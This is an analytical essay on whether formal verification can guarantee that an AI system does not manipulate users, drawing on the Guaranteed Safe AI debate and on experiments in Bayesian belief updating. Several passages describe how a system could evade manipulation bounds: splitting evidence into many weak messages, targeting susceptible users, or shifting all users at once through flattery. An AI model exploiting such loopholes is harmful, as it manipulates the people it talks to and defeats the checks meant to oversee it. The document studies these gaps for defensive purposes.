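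The Bayesian part of a hybrid requires a likelihood ratio for every message, and in ordinary conversation nobody knows that ratio. Cheng and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the strength of each piece of trial evidence, and crowdworkers largely agreed with its ratings. So even the Bayesian part may depend on a learned model, and an AI system could select messages whose strength that model estimates incorrectly.

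Hybrid models describe human behavior fairly well. Cheng and colleagues used real verdicts from 446 Old Bailey sessions to estimate how each session's judge weighed priors and evidence under Grether's rule. Strong language models given these weights matched the verdicts roughly 5% to 9% more often than models told only to play the judge's persona. Bourgin and colleagues had earlier proposed training a neural network on artificial data from a cognitive model before training it on human data, which helps when human data are scarce.

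Researchers can also use a learned model to find a better formula, then base the proof on the formula alone. Centaur's developers began with a simple rule for how people choose between two products with expert ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the rule did not, then revised the rule until it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes rules of this kind as short programs, some of which matched or beat Centaur.

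A verifier can analyse a short formula much more easily than a network with 70 billion parameters. The verifier would still need evidence that the formula holds for messages selected for their effect on people. Centaur can't supply that evidence because it was trained on choices from experiments where nobody was trying to exploit the participants' mistakes.

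## The view that no model of individual psychology can support a proof

Some sceptics think no formal model of one person's mind will be reliable enough to support a proof about what a message does to that person. They therefore think it makes little difference whether the model is Bayes' rule, an adjusted version of it or a trained network.

### Dickson's critique

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people can prove things about symbols and rules but not about the physical world, so any guarantee covers only a model of it. He criticizes a paper on provably safe systems by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro and the framework that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). For comparison, he describes the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that bugs would not make its onboard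 software fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Similarly, a proof about a chatbot's code would leave out what happens when someone reads its replies.

Dickson does not expect "chatbots that come with proofs that they will never misinform". A developer can't know in advance whether a user will post a chatbot's reply on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds a model of human psychology should cover. It is also unclear what counts as misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

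A guarantee against manipulation can avoid the question of whose minds to model by covering only the person in the conversation. Dickson would reply that even one mind is too much to model. He assumes that the model must be precise, and points out that a project at Google took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. This is the weakest part of his case. An engineer can set a safe limit on a bridge's load without knowing the position of every atom, and a proof about a person likewise needs only a limit that holds. One commenter on Dickson's post objected similarly to what he said about synthetic DNA. Dickson had argued that a safety proof would require simulating whole human bodies for years, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed narrower checks, such as machines that provably can't make certain pathogens.

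Another commenter on the same post gave an argument that does not depend on precision. A programmer can prove that a program is secure against attack, because the proof concerns the program's own behaviour. It is much harder to prove that the program will never damage something else, such as a remote database server with a bug that a series of innocent-looking requests would trigger. The proof would have to account for undiscovered bugs. A human mind is like that server, except that nobody has its source code. Each message in a conversation could pass every known test while the whole series exploits a weakness that psychologists have never described.

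Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He hopes to design "social mechanisms" that provably resist manipulation in the same way. But although the owner of a faulty server can replace it with one built to be proved safe, nobody can redesign the users. An institution can change its procedures, for instance by requiring two people to approve a large payment, but this limits the damage a manipulated employee can do without preventing the manipulation.

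### The challenge and the defenders' reply

Ammann, who wrote the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, answered Dickson and other critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a device will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. Such a model doesn't need complete data about initial conditions, and it can often leave out the finest details. When Google DeepMind trained a robot to play table tennis in simulation, the hardest part to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated this contact well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. This is a more serious problem for a guarantee against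 manipulation, because a similar error in modelling a reader could make the guarantee false, whereas the robot would only lose a point.

Ammann also wrote that the approach addresses AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis asked how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that prevents AI from exploiting it. The commenter suspected that the proposal amounted to not building such systems, or to using them only for tasks with provably unique answers, and asked how much economically valuable work that would leave. Another commenter suggested limiting how much a system may output instead of modelling how its output affects people. This assumes that people are safe from messages below some number of bits, though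 nobody yet knows that number.

Ammann had already conceded much of this in the essay. She thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their differences. She also doubts that it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally seems intractable. A developer could get around the specification problem by specifying something narrow, such as a limit on how far a user's confidence in an investment may rise, but would then have to predict individual users.

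These concessions are consistent with her plan to contain powerful AI and use it for jobs such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. An AI system that only produces schedules for a grid has few opportunities to manipulate anyone. But the plan protects people by keeping the system away from them, and does not prove that what the system might tell them is harmless.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In a later comment on Ammann's essay, he called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and non-vacuous. He also complained that advocates limit the approach to well-understood domains when discussing whether it can work, but justify it by the need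 for guarantees on near-future AI in general. He has a point about manipulation, because Ammann cites the ability to exploit human psychology as a reason to want guarantees, but the uses she recommends exclude the conversations in which manipulation is most likely.

The programme has since moved further towards software and machines. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists dozens of possible applications, from processors to vaccine supply chains, and none involves chatbots or persuasion.

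### Coverage against usefulness

Sceptics argue that a human model broad enough to cover every possible reaction cannot support a useful proof, and that restricting the model enough to allow such a proof may exclude reactions that real people have.

Both problems are familiar from the verification of software and machines. *SpecRL* (2026) describes specifications so loose that any program satisfies them, which means that passing shows nothing about what a program does. A human model that lets any message lead to any belief has the same flaw. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which engineers verify a system as if its sensors had no noise. A monitor that compared this noise-free model with the real system would almost always reject the model. A proof that treats users as exact Bayesians makes the same kind of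 assumption.

Logically, there is room between the two, because a sound over-approximation can allow more than people's real reactions and still exclude every unacceptable one:

real reactions ⊆ reactions the model allows ⊆ acceptable reactions

Such a model exists whenever people's real reactions are all acceptable.

It is hard to establish the limits of how people really react. An engineer who knows a heater's power and how quickly the device loses heat can calculate the highest temperature it will reach, even in untested conditions. Psychologists know of nothing like the conservation of energy that would cap how far a sentence can change a belief. Their limits come from the particular people and messages in their experiments, and a stronger reaction than any seen there would break no known law. This is the sceptics' best argument, and Ammann's temperature example doesn't answer it, because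 it assumes that the engineer already knows the limit.

Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not merely practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for solving every case. Some proofs could therefore require a great deal of computation, but this doesn't rule out an accurate limit on how people react, or a system simple enough to check against one.

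A developer could also settle for less than a proof. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* explains that bug-finding tools are usually designed without a guarantee of finding every bug, so that they run faster and give fewer false warnings. A filter for manipulative messages designed the same way could still be useful, but it would not provide a guarantee.

### One person or many

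Martinez Suñé objected that Dickson had misdescribed the approach, because a specification can allow some probability of harm. It is hard to say, though, what such a probability means for a single person. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on a random sample of users and finds that 1% of them shift their belief by more than 10 points. A user picked at random then has about a 1% chance of such a shift. But if 1% of people always react this strongly and the rest never do, the chance is 100% for some users and zero for everyone else. A system that can recognise susceptible users from what they write could target them. So a probabilistic guarantee does not remove the dilemma for an individual.

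Averages over a large population are much easier to estimate. A grid operator can predict the demand of a million households quite well, even though it can't predict when any one of them will boil a kettle. Similarly, a developer can measure a fixed message's average effect without any theory of psychology. If 10,000 randomly chosen people read the message and report their beliefs before and after, their average shift will almost certainly be within three percentage points of the average shift for the whole population.

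However, an average can hide the manipulation that a guarantee is supposed to prevent. The table shows three imaginary messages, each read by 100 people.

| Message | Effect on the readers | Average shift | Readers who move more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All rise by 1 point | +1 | 0 |
| B | One rises by 80 points, the others don't move | +0.8 | 1 |
| C | Half rise by 20 points, half fall by 20 | 0 | 100 |

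All three messages satisfy a limit of one point on the average shift. If a million people read message B and responded in the same proportions, 10,000 of them would move by 80 points. A limit on the share of readers who move more than 10 points would be better, since it would rule out C and, if strict enough, B. A trial can estimate that share too. But the result would still be a claim about how many people the system affects, so it would not guarantee that any particular person will be unaffected.

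Large numbers also help less when something pushes everyone in the same direction. The grid operator's forecast fails if a million households all boil a kettle at once. A chatbot with millions of users can have this effect, because a new version that flatters everyone changes all their conversations together, and a trial of the old version would give no warning. Ammann's thesis is also cautious about large populations, and suggests that in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

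### A short list of messages

Restricting what the system can say makes the problem easier. Suppose a medication app can send only four different reminders. Researchers can test each one on thousands of people, but they can't test every sequence, because a series of 30 daily reminders has 4^30 possibilities, or about a billion billion. The sequence could matter, since a user who ignores one alarming reminder might panic after ten. The developer would need either evidence that past reminders don't affect how users respond to later ones or a model of how their effects build up.

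Engineers do build formal models of people for narrow tasks, to verify a machine together with its user. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) classifies such models partly by whether they can represent what the human believes. It finds that they generally lack support for uncertainty, and attributes this to the complexity of verifying uncertain systems. A conservative model of a user would need that support, because it has to allow for several possible reactions to the same message.

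Even the broadest human model is useful in some narrow tasks. Suppose a payment assistant can only ask its user to approve or reject a transfer, and the bank caps transfers at £50 a day. A model in which the user may give either answer, for any reason, covers everyone and is enough to prove that the assistant can't cost her more than £50 a day in transfers, however manipulative its requests are. The proof works because the specification limits the consequences of her choice. If the specification instead limited how often the assistant could talk her into approving, the same model couldn't support a proof, because it allows her to approve every time.

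## How far people's updating departs from Bayes' rule

A model of human updating needs to include how large people's errors are and how much they vary if it is to set useful limits on belief change. Psychologists have measured these errors since the 1960s, mostly with urns and decks of cards, because the experimenter can then calculate the correct answer exactly. The errors are often large, but the bigger problem for a proof is that they change with the amount of evidence, its strength and the person who receives it.

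### Urns and cards

A typical problem comes from the psychologist Ward Edwards, as Benjamin (2018) recounts in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips, of which 8 are red and 4 are blue. When asked how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn, most people answer 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four extra red chips give odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1.

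Someone who answers 70% has updated only as much as a single red chip would justify. Grether's rule weights the evidence by c and the prior by d, and an answer of 70% corresponds to c = 0.25.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a more extreme pattern with two large decks of cards. One deck had the letter a on two-thirds of its cards and b on the rest, and the other had the opposite proportions. Three groups of people each considered a different sample from a randomly chosen deck and judged how likely it was that the sample came from the deck with more a's.

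| Sample | Correct answer | Median answer | c that fits the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 a's, 4 b's | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 a's, 20 b's | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

People seem to have judged by the proportion of a's, which is two-thirds in every sample. The correct answer depends on how many more a's than b's there are, so two a's out of two are as strong evidence as 51 out of 100. Later experiments found that people take some account of sample size, but less than half as much as they should. No single c fits the answers in the table. A modeller who estimated c from the six-card sample would predict a belief above 99.9% for the 60-card sample, where the median answer was 70%.

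Benjamin combined the results of 16 papers on problems of this kind to estimate c, the power to which people in effect raise the likelihood ratio when they update. Under Bayes' rule, c is 1. When the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, the average c was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. After a single chip or card, it was 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. For a reader at 50% who sees a supplement review with a likelihood ratio of 3, these values predict a final belief between 55% and 72%, compared with 75% under Bayes' rule.

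People may underreact partly because they misjudge likelihoods, even if they then apply Bayes' rule to them quite well. In 1968, Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students to update their beliefs on samples and to estimate how often each sample would occur. The students overestimated how often unusual results would occur in the larger samples, and their updated beliefs were close to what Bayes' rule gives with those mistaken estimates. But misjudged likelihoods can't explain why people also underreact to a single chip drawn from an urn, since they presumably know that an urn with 70% red chips yields a red one 70% of the time.

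Another possible explanation is that people avoid stating extreme probabilities, which probably accounts for some of the underinference but not all of it. Griffin and Tversky gave people four problems with the same correct answer but different sample sizes, and the median answers were less extreme for the larger samples. In one experiment, students with 114 hours of instruction and practice in probability came much closer to Bayes' rule, but few chatbot users will have had that much training.

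### Neglect of the prior

Other well-known problems seem to show the opposite error. In one, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identifies the colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Green. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was Green is 41%. When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel posed the problem to high-school graduates, the most common answer was 80%, which ignores the proportions of cabs. Only about 10% of them came close to 41%.

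People who believe the witness too readily may still be underreacting to evidence, because base-rate neglect (a low d) and underinference (a low c) can occur together. Benjamin estimates an average d of 0.60, or 0.43 when participants were paid. The table shows how someone with a c of 0.7 and a d of 0.6 updates when she sees the supplement review.

| Belief before the review | Ideal Bayesian | Reader with c = 0.7, d = 0.6 |
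|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 27% |
| 20% | 43% | 48% |
| 50% | 75% | 68% |
| 80% | 92% | 83% |
| 95% | 98% | 93% |

Someone who underweights both the evidence and her prior belief updates less than Bayes' rule prescribes if she starts at 50%, where the prior has no effect, but can update more than it prescribes if she starts out sceptical. A limit on belief change derived from an ideal Bayesian could therefore fail for people with good reason to doubt a false claim, the people a guarantee should protect most.

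If she starts at 95%, a favourable review even lowers her belief, because discounting her prior lowers it more than the review raises it. Griffin and Tversky observed this effect when they told people that one possibility had a 90% chance and then described a sample that slightly favoured it. The median answer was 70%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 95%.

Even an empty message may have some effect. In an experiment by Troutman and Shanteau, people who had seen two beads gave an average probability of 69.9% that the beads came from a particular one of two boxes. The experimenter then drew no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. In some experiments with uninformative descriptions of people, participants ignored the prior completely, while in others they kept to it.

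How much base-rate neglect matters for persuasion depends on where the prior comes from. In the cab problem, the experimenter supplies it as a statistic, and people may ignore it because it seems irrelevant to the accident. When Tversky and Kahneman instead told people that 85% of the city's cab accidents involved Blue cabs, far fewer neglected it. In persuasion, the prior is usually the person's own opinion. The closest laboratory equivalent is an experiment in which people receive signals one at a time, so that each belief becomes the prior for the next. For these experiments, Benjamin reports average values of 0.88 for d and 0.53 for c. With those values, the review takes a reader from 5% to 12%, less than the ideal Bayesian's 14%. The bound fails only if she starts below about 1%.

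Base-rate neglect therefore adds little to a prediction about one message, unless the person is almost certain beforehand. It matters more in a long conversation, because each new message also reduces the weight of all the earlier ones. After ten such reviews, the reader who began at 20% would be at 96%, while an ideal Bayesian would be above 99.9%. Further reviews of the same strength could never take her much past 99%. A rebuttal would also affect her more at the end of the conversation than at the beginning. However, people sometimes overweight evidence that agrees with what they already believe, which has the opposite effect. In 2018, Benjamin knew of no work on how the two tendencies interact.

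### Weak evidence and strong evidence

The finding that people mostly underreact comes from experiments with fairly strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that Benjamin's survey lists more than 500 experimental treatments with simple binary signals, and that none used a signal with a likelihood ratio below 1.5. They gave 500 people problems with 16 strengths of evidence, ranging from almost uninformative to a likelihood ratio of about 20. People overreacted when the ratio was below about 1.8 and underreacted when it was higher.

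A simple formula fits the average answers well. If the strength of evidence is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, then

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The table gives the formula's predictions for someone who starts at 50%.

| Likelihood ratio | Ideal Bayesian | Predicted belief | Equivalent c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 1.22 | 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
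| 3 | 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 9 | 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 19 | 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to imprecise perception of how strong evidence is. People who are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is rely partly on their idea of how strong evidence usually is, so they overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate that of strong evidence. In support of this account, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, and errors shrank with practice. A dislike of answering 50% does not explain the overreaction to weak evidence, because 69 of 72 people gave that answer when a card carried no information.

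The same pattern appeared in the prices of sports bets and of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a piece of market news, so Augenblick and colleagues instead tested prices against a property of Bayesian updating. As a Bayesian's belief p changes, the expected sum of the squared changes equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news revealed little about it, and too little when the outcome was near. This is evidence that the pattern holds when people have money at stake, although market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

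Overreaction to weak evidence creates a loophole in a manipulation guarantee. Suppose a system presents evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in one message. The formula predicts that a reader at 50% will move to 72%. If the system splits the evidence into ten equal pieces and she judges each one separately, she will reach 84%. With 100 pieces, she will reach 95%. An ideal Bayesian would reach 75% in every case, so capping the total evidence in a conversation would not stop this reader's belief from rising above the ideal Bayesian's.

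The calculation assumes that she gives full weight to her earlier beliefs and considers each piece of evidence separately. Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to three cards shown at once than to one card with the same total strength. A verifier would therefore need to know how people group the messages they receive as well as how strong each message is.

### Differences between people

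Two people who give a claim the same probability may differ in how sure they are of that figure. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed participants a grid of 100 black and white squares for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds. The share of white squares was the prior probability that a randomly chosen square was white. Participants then saw the result of a test on that square, which was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

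An ideal Bayesian's answer in this task depends on her average estimate of the prior, not on how confident she is in it. Yet when participants had longer to look, they were more confident and gave more weight to the prior and less to the test. Everyone did the version with less viewing time first, so practice may account for some of the difference. If confidence does change how people weigh the prior and the test, a sender could make someone easier to persuade by first getting her to doubt her own judgment, even if her estimate stayed the same.

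Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) asked people to guess the percentage of red balls in an urn and to report how likely they thought each possible percentage was. Under a model with only two kinds of error, people as a group appeared to overreact to evidence and neglect their priors. When the model allowed for more biases, only the neglect of priors remained at the group level. Individuals still departed from Bayes' rule, in directions that largely offset one another.

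The most common individual bias was the hot-hand fallacy, which in this experiment meant drawing too strong a conclusion after a run of the same colour. A chatbot could sway someone prone to this bias more by presenting the facts that support its case in a row than by mixing them with unfavourable ones.

In several of the experiments Benjamin reviews, between a third and a half of participants left their belief unchanged after a signal. An average c of 0.5 could therefore describe a group in which half the people ignore the evidence and the other half update as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Most of these studies found that the participants who did update still updated too little. Even so, a verifier that applied the average to everyone would underestimate how much evidence changes the beliefs of the most responsive users.

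A user's opinion of a chatbot affects how much she believes what it tells her, so it also matters how people update their opinions of an AI's accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct and estimated the chance that the next one would be. Their estimates moved about 52% as far as the Bayesian benchmark, which the experimenters calculated from participants' own forecasts of how a right or wrong answer would change their minds. Many of these forecasts failed quality checks, so the main estimate uses fewer than half of the trials, but looser criteria gave 47% to 49%.

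The 52% figure is a share of the distance in percentage points, whereas the average c of 0.53 in the experiments with successive signals is a weight on the log-odds scale. A modeller can't substitute one for the other, even though the numbers are close.

Each 10-point increase in a person's opinion at the end of one task raised their starting opinion in the next by about 3 points. People with a greater general tendency to trust automation also started with higher opinions, about 8 points higher for each step on a five-point scale. A user who has found an assistant reliable at one job may therefore give its investment advice too much weight and be slow to lower her opinion when the advice turns out badly.

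### From urns to arguments

An argument in words has no known likelihood ratio, so a researcher can't compare a reader's change of mind with a correct answer. The researcher can instead give the same message to two groups with different priors. Bayes' rule multiplies both groups' odds by the same unknown likelihood ratio, so the ratio between their odds should stay the same.

Kahneman and Tversky used this method with written descriptions of people. One described Jack, a careful man of 45 who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They told one group that the description came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. The second group's odds that the man was an engineer should have been 5.4 times the first group's. Averaged over five such descriptions, the groups' answers were 50% and 55%, so the second group's odds were only about 1.2 times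 the first's. In Grether's rule, that is a d of about 0.12.

Other researchers have replicated the result many times, though often with less extreme neglect, so base-rate neglect isn't limited to experiments with chips and cards. However, Jack's description wasn't written to persuade anyone, and the participants had no opinion of him beforehand. The experiment also measures only d. The likelihood ratio of the description is unknown, so the experiment can't show whether people underreact to words as they do to chips.

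A problem's subject matter can affect how much people underreact to evidence or neglect base rates. Accounting students underreacted less when Eger and Dickhaut presented an urn problem as an accounting problem. But Ganguly, Kagel and Moser found more base-rate neglect in an experimental market when they described it in terms of shares rather than balls and urns.

Some of the underreaction in laboratories may be a sensible habit. Winkler and Murphy argued in 1973 that successive pieces of evidence in everyday life often overlap, so people are right to discount them, and that people carry this habit into experiments where the draws are independent. Benjamin replies that this can't account for all the results, since people also give inconsistent answers to different versions of the same question. He still advises caution in applying laboratory results elsewhere without evidence from outside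 the laboratory. He considers that evidence relatively good for base-rate neglect but lacking for most of the other biases he reviews.

The urn experiments are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed bound than for supplying its numbers. They give good reason to test a bound on sceptical users, on evidence split into small pieces and on long conversations, but much less reason to trust any particular value of c for an argument. Even the highest value in the table of weak and strong evidence, 1.9, might be too low for a cautious developer to use. It would allow a message with a likelihood ratio of 3 to take a reader from 50% to 89%, but it is an average for people looking at playing cards. Some individuals exceeded it, and a skilfully worded argument might too.

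## Whether priors, likelihoods and motives can be measured

In an urn experiment, the experimenter can set the prior and the likelihoods. A verifier checking a conversation has to infer what the user believed beforehand, and how strong she thinks each message is as evidence, from only what she says and does.

### One belief, many explanations

Suppose that after reading a review of a supplement, a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the supplement works. Her posterior odds are 3:2, and any prior odds and likelihood ratio that multiply to 1.5 will produce them.

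| Prior | Likelihood ratio she gives the review | Effect of the review | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | Large rise | 60% |
| 33% | 3 | Moderate rise | 60% |
| 50% | 1.5 | Small rise | 60% |
| 60% | 1 | None | 60% |
| 75% | 0.5 | Fall | 60% |

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if observable behaviour can determine it. Neither the prior nor the likelihood ratio is identifiable from this one answer, and the verifier can't even tell whether the review made her more or less confident.

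Asking the reader for her belief before the review as well would give the prior. The likelihood ratio would follow from the two answers only if she obeys Bayes' rule, and those answers can't show whether she does. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, review how little the rule excludes. Shmaya and Yariv proved that a person's beliefs are consistent with it whenever her prior lies between the posteriors she would reach after different messages. A reader who would go from 20% to 60% after a review, and to 15% if none appeared, could be a Bayesian who expects a review one time in nine. Even a reader whose belief would rise whether or not a review appeared could be Bayesian, if she also expects other messages that never arrive. Molavi proved that once people can be wrong about how often messages appear, the rule excludes only coming to believe something to which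 they had given zero probability.

### Asking people, telling them and watching them

The most direct way to measure priors and likelihoods is to ask people for them. Cao and colleagues did this in 2019 with a puzzle about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and gave a new estimate. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) re-analysed the answers of 294 participants. The participants' new estimates were close to those that Bayes' rule gives from their own priors and likelihoods.

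However, surgery makes this test easy to pass. Suppose a participant starts at 60% and thinks that 30% of male doctors and 1% of male nurses perform surgery. Her likelihood ratio is 30, so learning that the man operated should take her to 98%. If she had said 2% of nurses, the ratio would be 15 and she should still reach 96%. A twofold error in her likelihoods, equal to one bit of evidence, would therefore barely show up in the comparison.

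People also reported different final beliefs depending on whether they had estimated the likelihoods first, so measuring one input can change the other answers. Some may also have hidden what they thought. Cao and colleagues found that participants judged another person unintelligent and immoral for saying that the surgeon was more likely to be a man, even though their own estimates implied the same.

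For their new data, Vitali and Banaji asked two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same questions 420 times each. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. A developer who used such a model to estimate a user's likelihoods would get no usable limit.

An experimenter can instead tell people one of the inputs. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, told 501 Americans that signals about political statements would be right two times in three, which makes the likelihood ratio 2. But people may not believe what an experimenter tells them. In a second study, 1,004 people judged the signals' accuracy for themselves, and their beliefs moved much less than those judgements warranted. Tappin and colleagues infer that some participants in the original study probably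 did not apply the two-thirds figure. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants acted as if they did not fully trust what they had been told about their signals.

In *PriorProbe*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) estimate people's priors and likelihoods from their choices, without asking them for probabilities. Each of the 55 participants completed 1,000 trials with pictures of faces. In some trials, a participant saw the name of an emotion and picked the face that fitted it better, which depends on her likelihoods. In others, she saw a face and picked the emotion that fitted it better, which depends on both her likelihoods and her prior. Each choice determined what she saw next. If people choose options in proportion to how well they fit, a participant's prior for each emotion can be estimated from how often she picks it, after a correction for how the computer selected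 the options.

When Yan and colleagues added the recovered priors to a neural network, its accuracy at predicting how each person would label ambiguous faces rose from 23.9% to 37.1%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. This is good evidence that individual priors can be measured, but measuring one prior over seven emotions took a long session. A chatbot user has beliefs about many claims, and those beliefs may change during the conversation.

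### A verifier with the wrong prior

For an ideal Bayesian user, a verifier needs to know the prior to enforce a limit stated in probabilities, but not to enforce a limit on movement in log odds. Suppose no conversation may raise a user's confidence in an investment from below 25% to above 50%. If the verifier thinks she starts at 10%, it can allow evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 9, which would bring her to exactly 50%. If she actually starts at 20%, the same evidence takes her to 69%.

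A verifier could avoid measuring the prior by assuming the worst starting point the rule covers, just under 25%, and allowing a likelihood ratio of only 3. But it would then withhold a lot of good evidence from people who start at 5%.

An error in the prior causes a different problem for guarantees about averages. An ideal Bayesian's expected posterior equals her prior only when she calculates the expectation from her own prior. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, consider two Bayesians, Anne and Bob, who start from different priors. When there are only two possibilities, such as a supplement that works or doesn't, Anne always expects evidence to move Bob's belief towards her prior but not past it, and Bob expects the same of Anne's belief. Each expects more informative evidence to move the other's belief further.

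Take again the website that runs a favourable review with probability 90% if the supplement works and 30% if it doesn't. The reader starts at 20%, but a verifier that starts at 50% expects a review with probability 0.6, so it calculates her average posterior as

0.6 × 3/7 + 0.4 × 1/29 = 27%

The table gives the same calculation for other verifiers, and for a website that always reveals the truth. The reader starts at 20% throughout.

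| Verifier's prior | Reader's expected belief after visiting the review website | Reader's expected belief after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 80% | 34% | 80% |

A specification that forbade any expected shift would therefore reject the website that is always truthful, unless the verifier shared the reader's prior, and would approve one that gave her no information. The developer could permit shifts towards the verifier's prior, but the acceptable direction of influence would then depend on the verifier's opinion. Kartik and colleagues also prove that Anne and Bob both expect more informative evidence to reduce their disagreement. A specification could instead require an expected reduction in disagreement, though checking this would still require both priors.

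### Distrust or a wish to believe

People may also judge evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion they want, which psychologists call directional motivated reasoning. It would add another unknown to the human model, the strength of the person's wish for that conclusion. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that most of the evidence for this reasoning in their field has another explanation, because people who reject a scientific report may want to be right but distrust its source.

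Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that humans are the main cause of climate change, then reads a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the claim. By Bayes' rule she should move to 43%, but she moves only to 22%. She may have resisted the report because she doesn't want the claim to be true. Or she may think that scientists would publish such a report with probability 90% if the claim were true and 80% if it were false. Her likelihood ratio would then be 1.125, and 22% would be the correct update.

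According to Druckman and McGrath, the difference is whether her opinion of the report depends on what she already believes about the climate. Her beliefs before and after reading it don't reveal this. Neither does her choice of what to read, because people tend to find sources that share their views credible. In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. This last group may have been defending their beliefs, or they may have trusted climate scientists less. Someone can even reasonably move in the opposite direction from a message if she thinks the speaker is well informed and has interests opposed to her own.

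Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. For a guarantee, it matters whether the sceptic distrusts scientists or is protecting a belief. If she distrusts scientists, the same report from a source she trusts might take her all the way to 43%, and a limit on belief change estimated from her reaction to scientists would be too low. A new messenger may make little difference if she is protecting a belief.

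Noor and Yang's theory suggests a test for distrust. They model a person who gives a weight τ to the likelihoods she has been told and the rest to an alternative of her own:

likelihood she uses = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × alternative likelihood

Suppose the supplement reader has a τ of 0.8 and otherwise thinks a review would appear half the time, whether or not the supplement works. If the website states probabilities of 90% and 30%, she uses 82% and 34%. Her likelihood ratio is 2.4, and she moves from 20% to 38%. If reviews are ten times rarer, with stated probabilities of 9% and 3%, the stated ratio is still 3. But she uses 17.2% and 12.4%, a ratio of 1.4, and moves only to 26%. A rarer message makes it seem more likely that the stated policy is wrong. Noor and Yang compare this to an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so unusual that the recipient suspects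 a scam.

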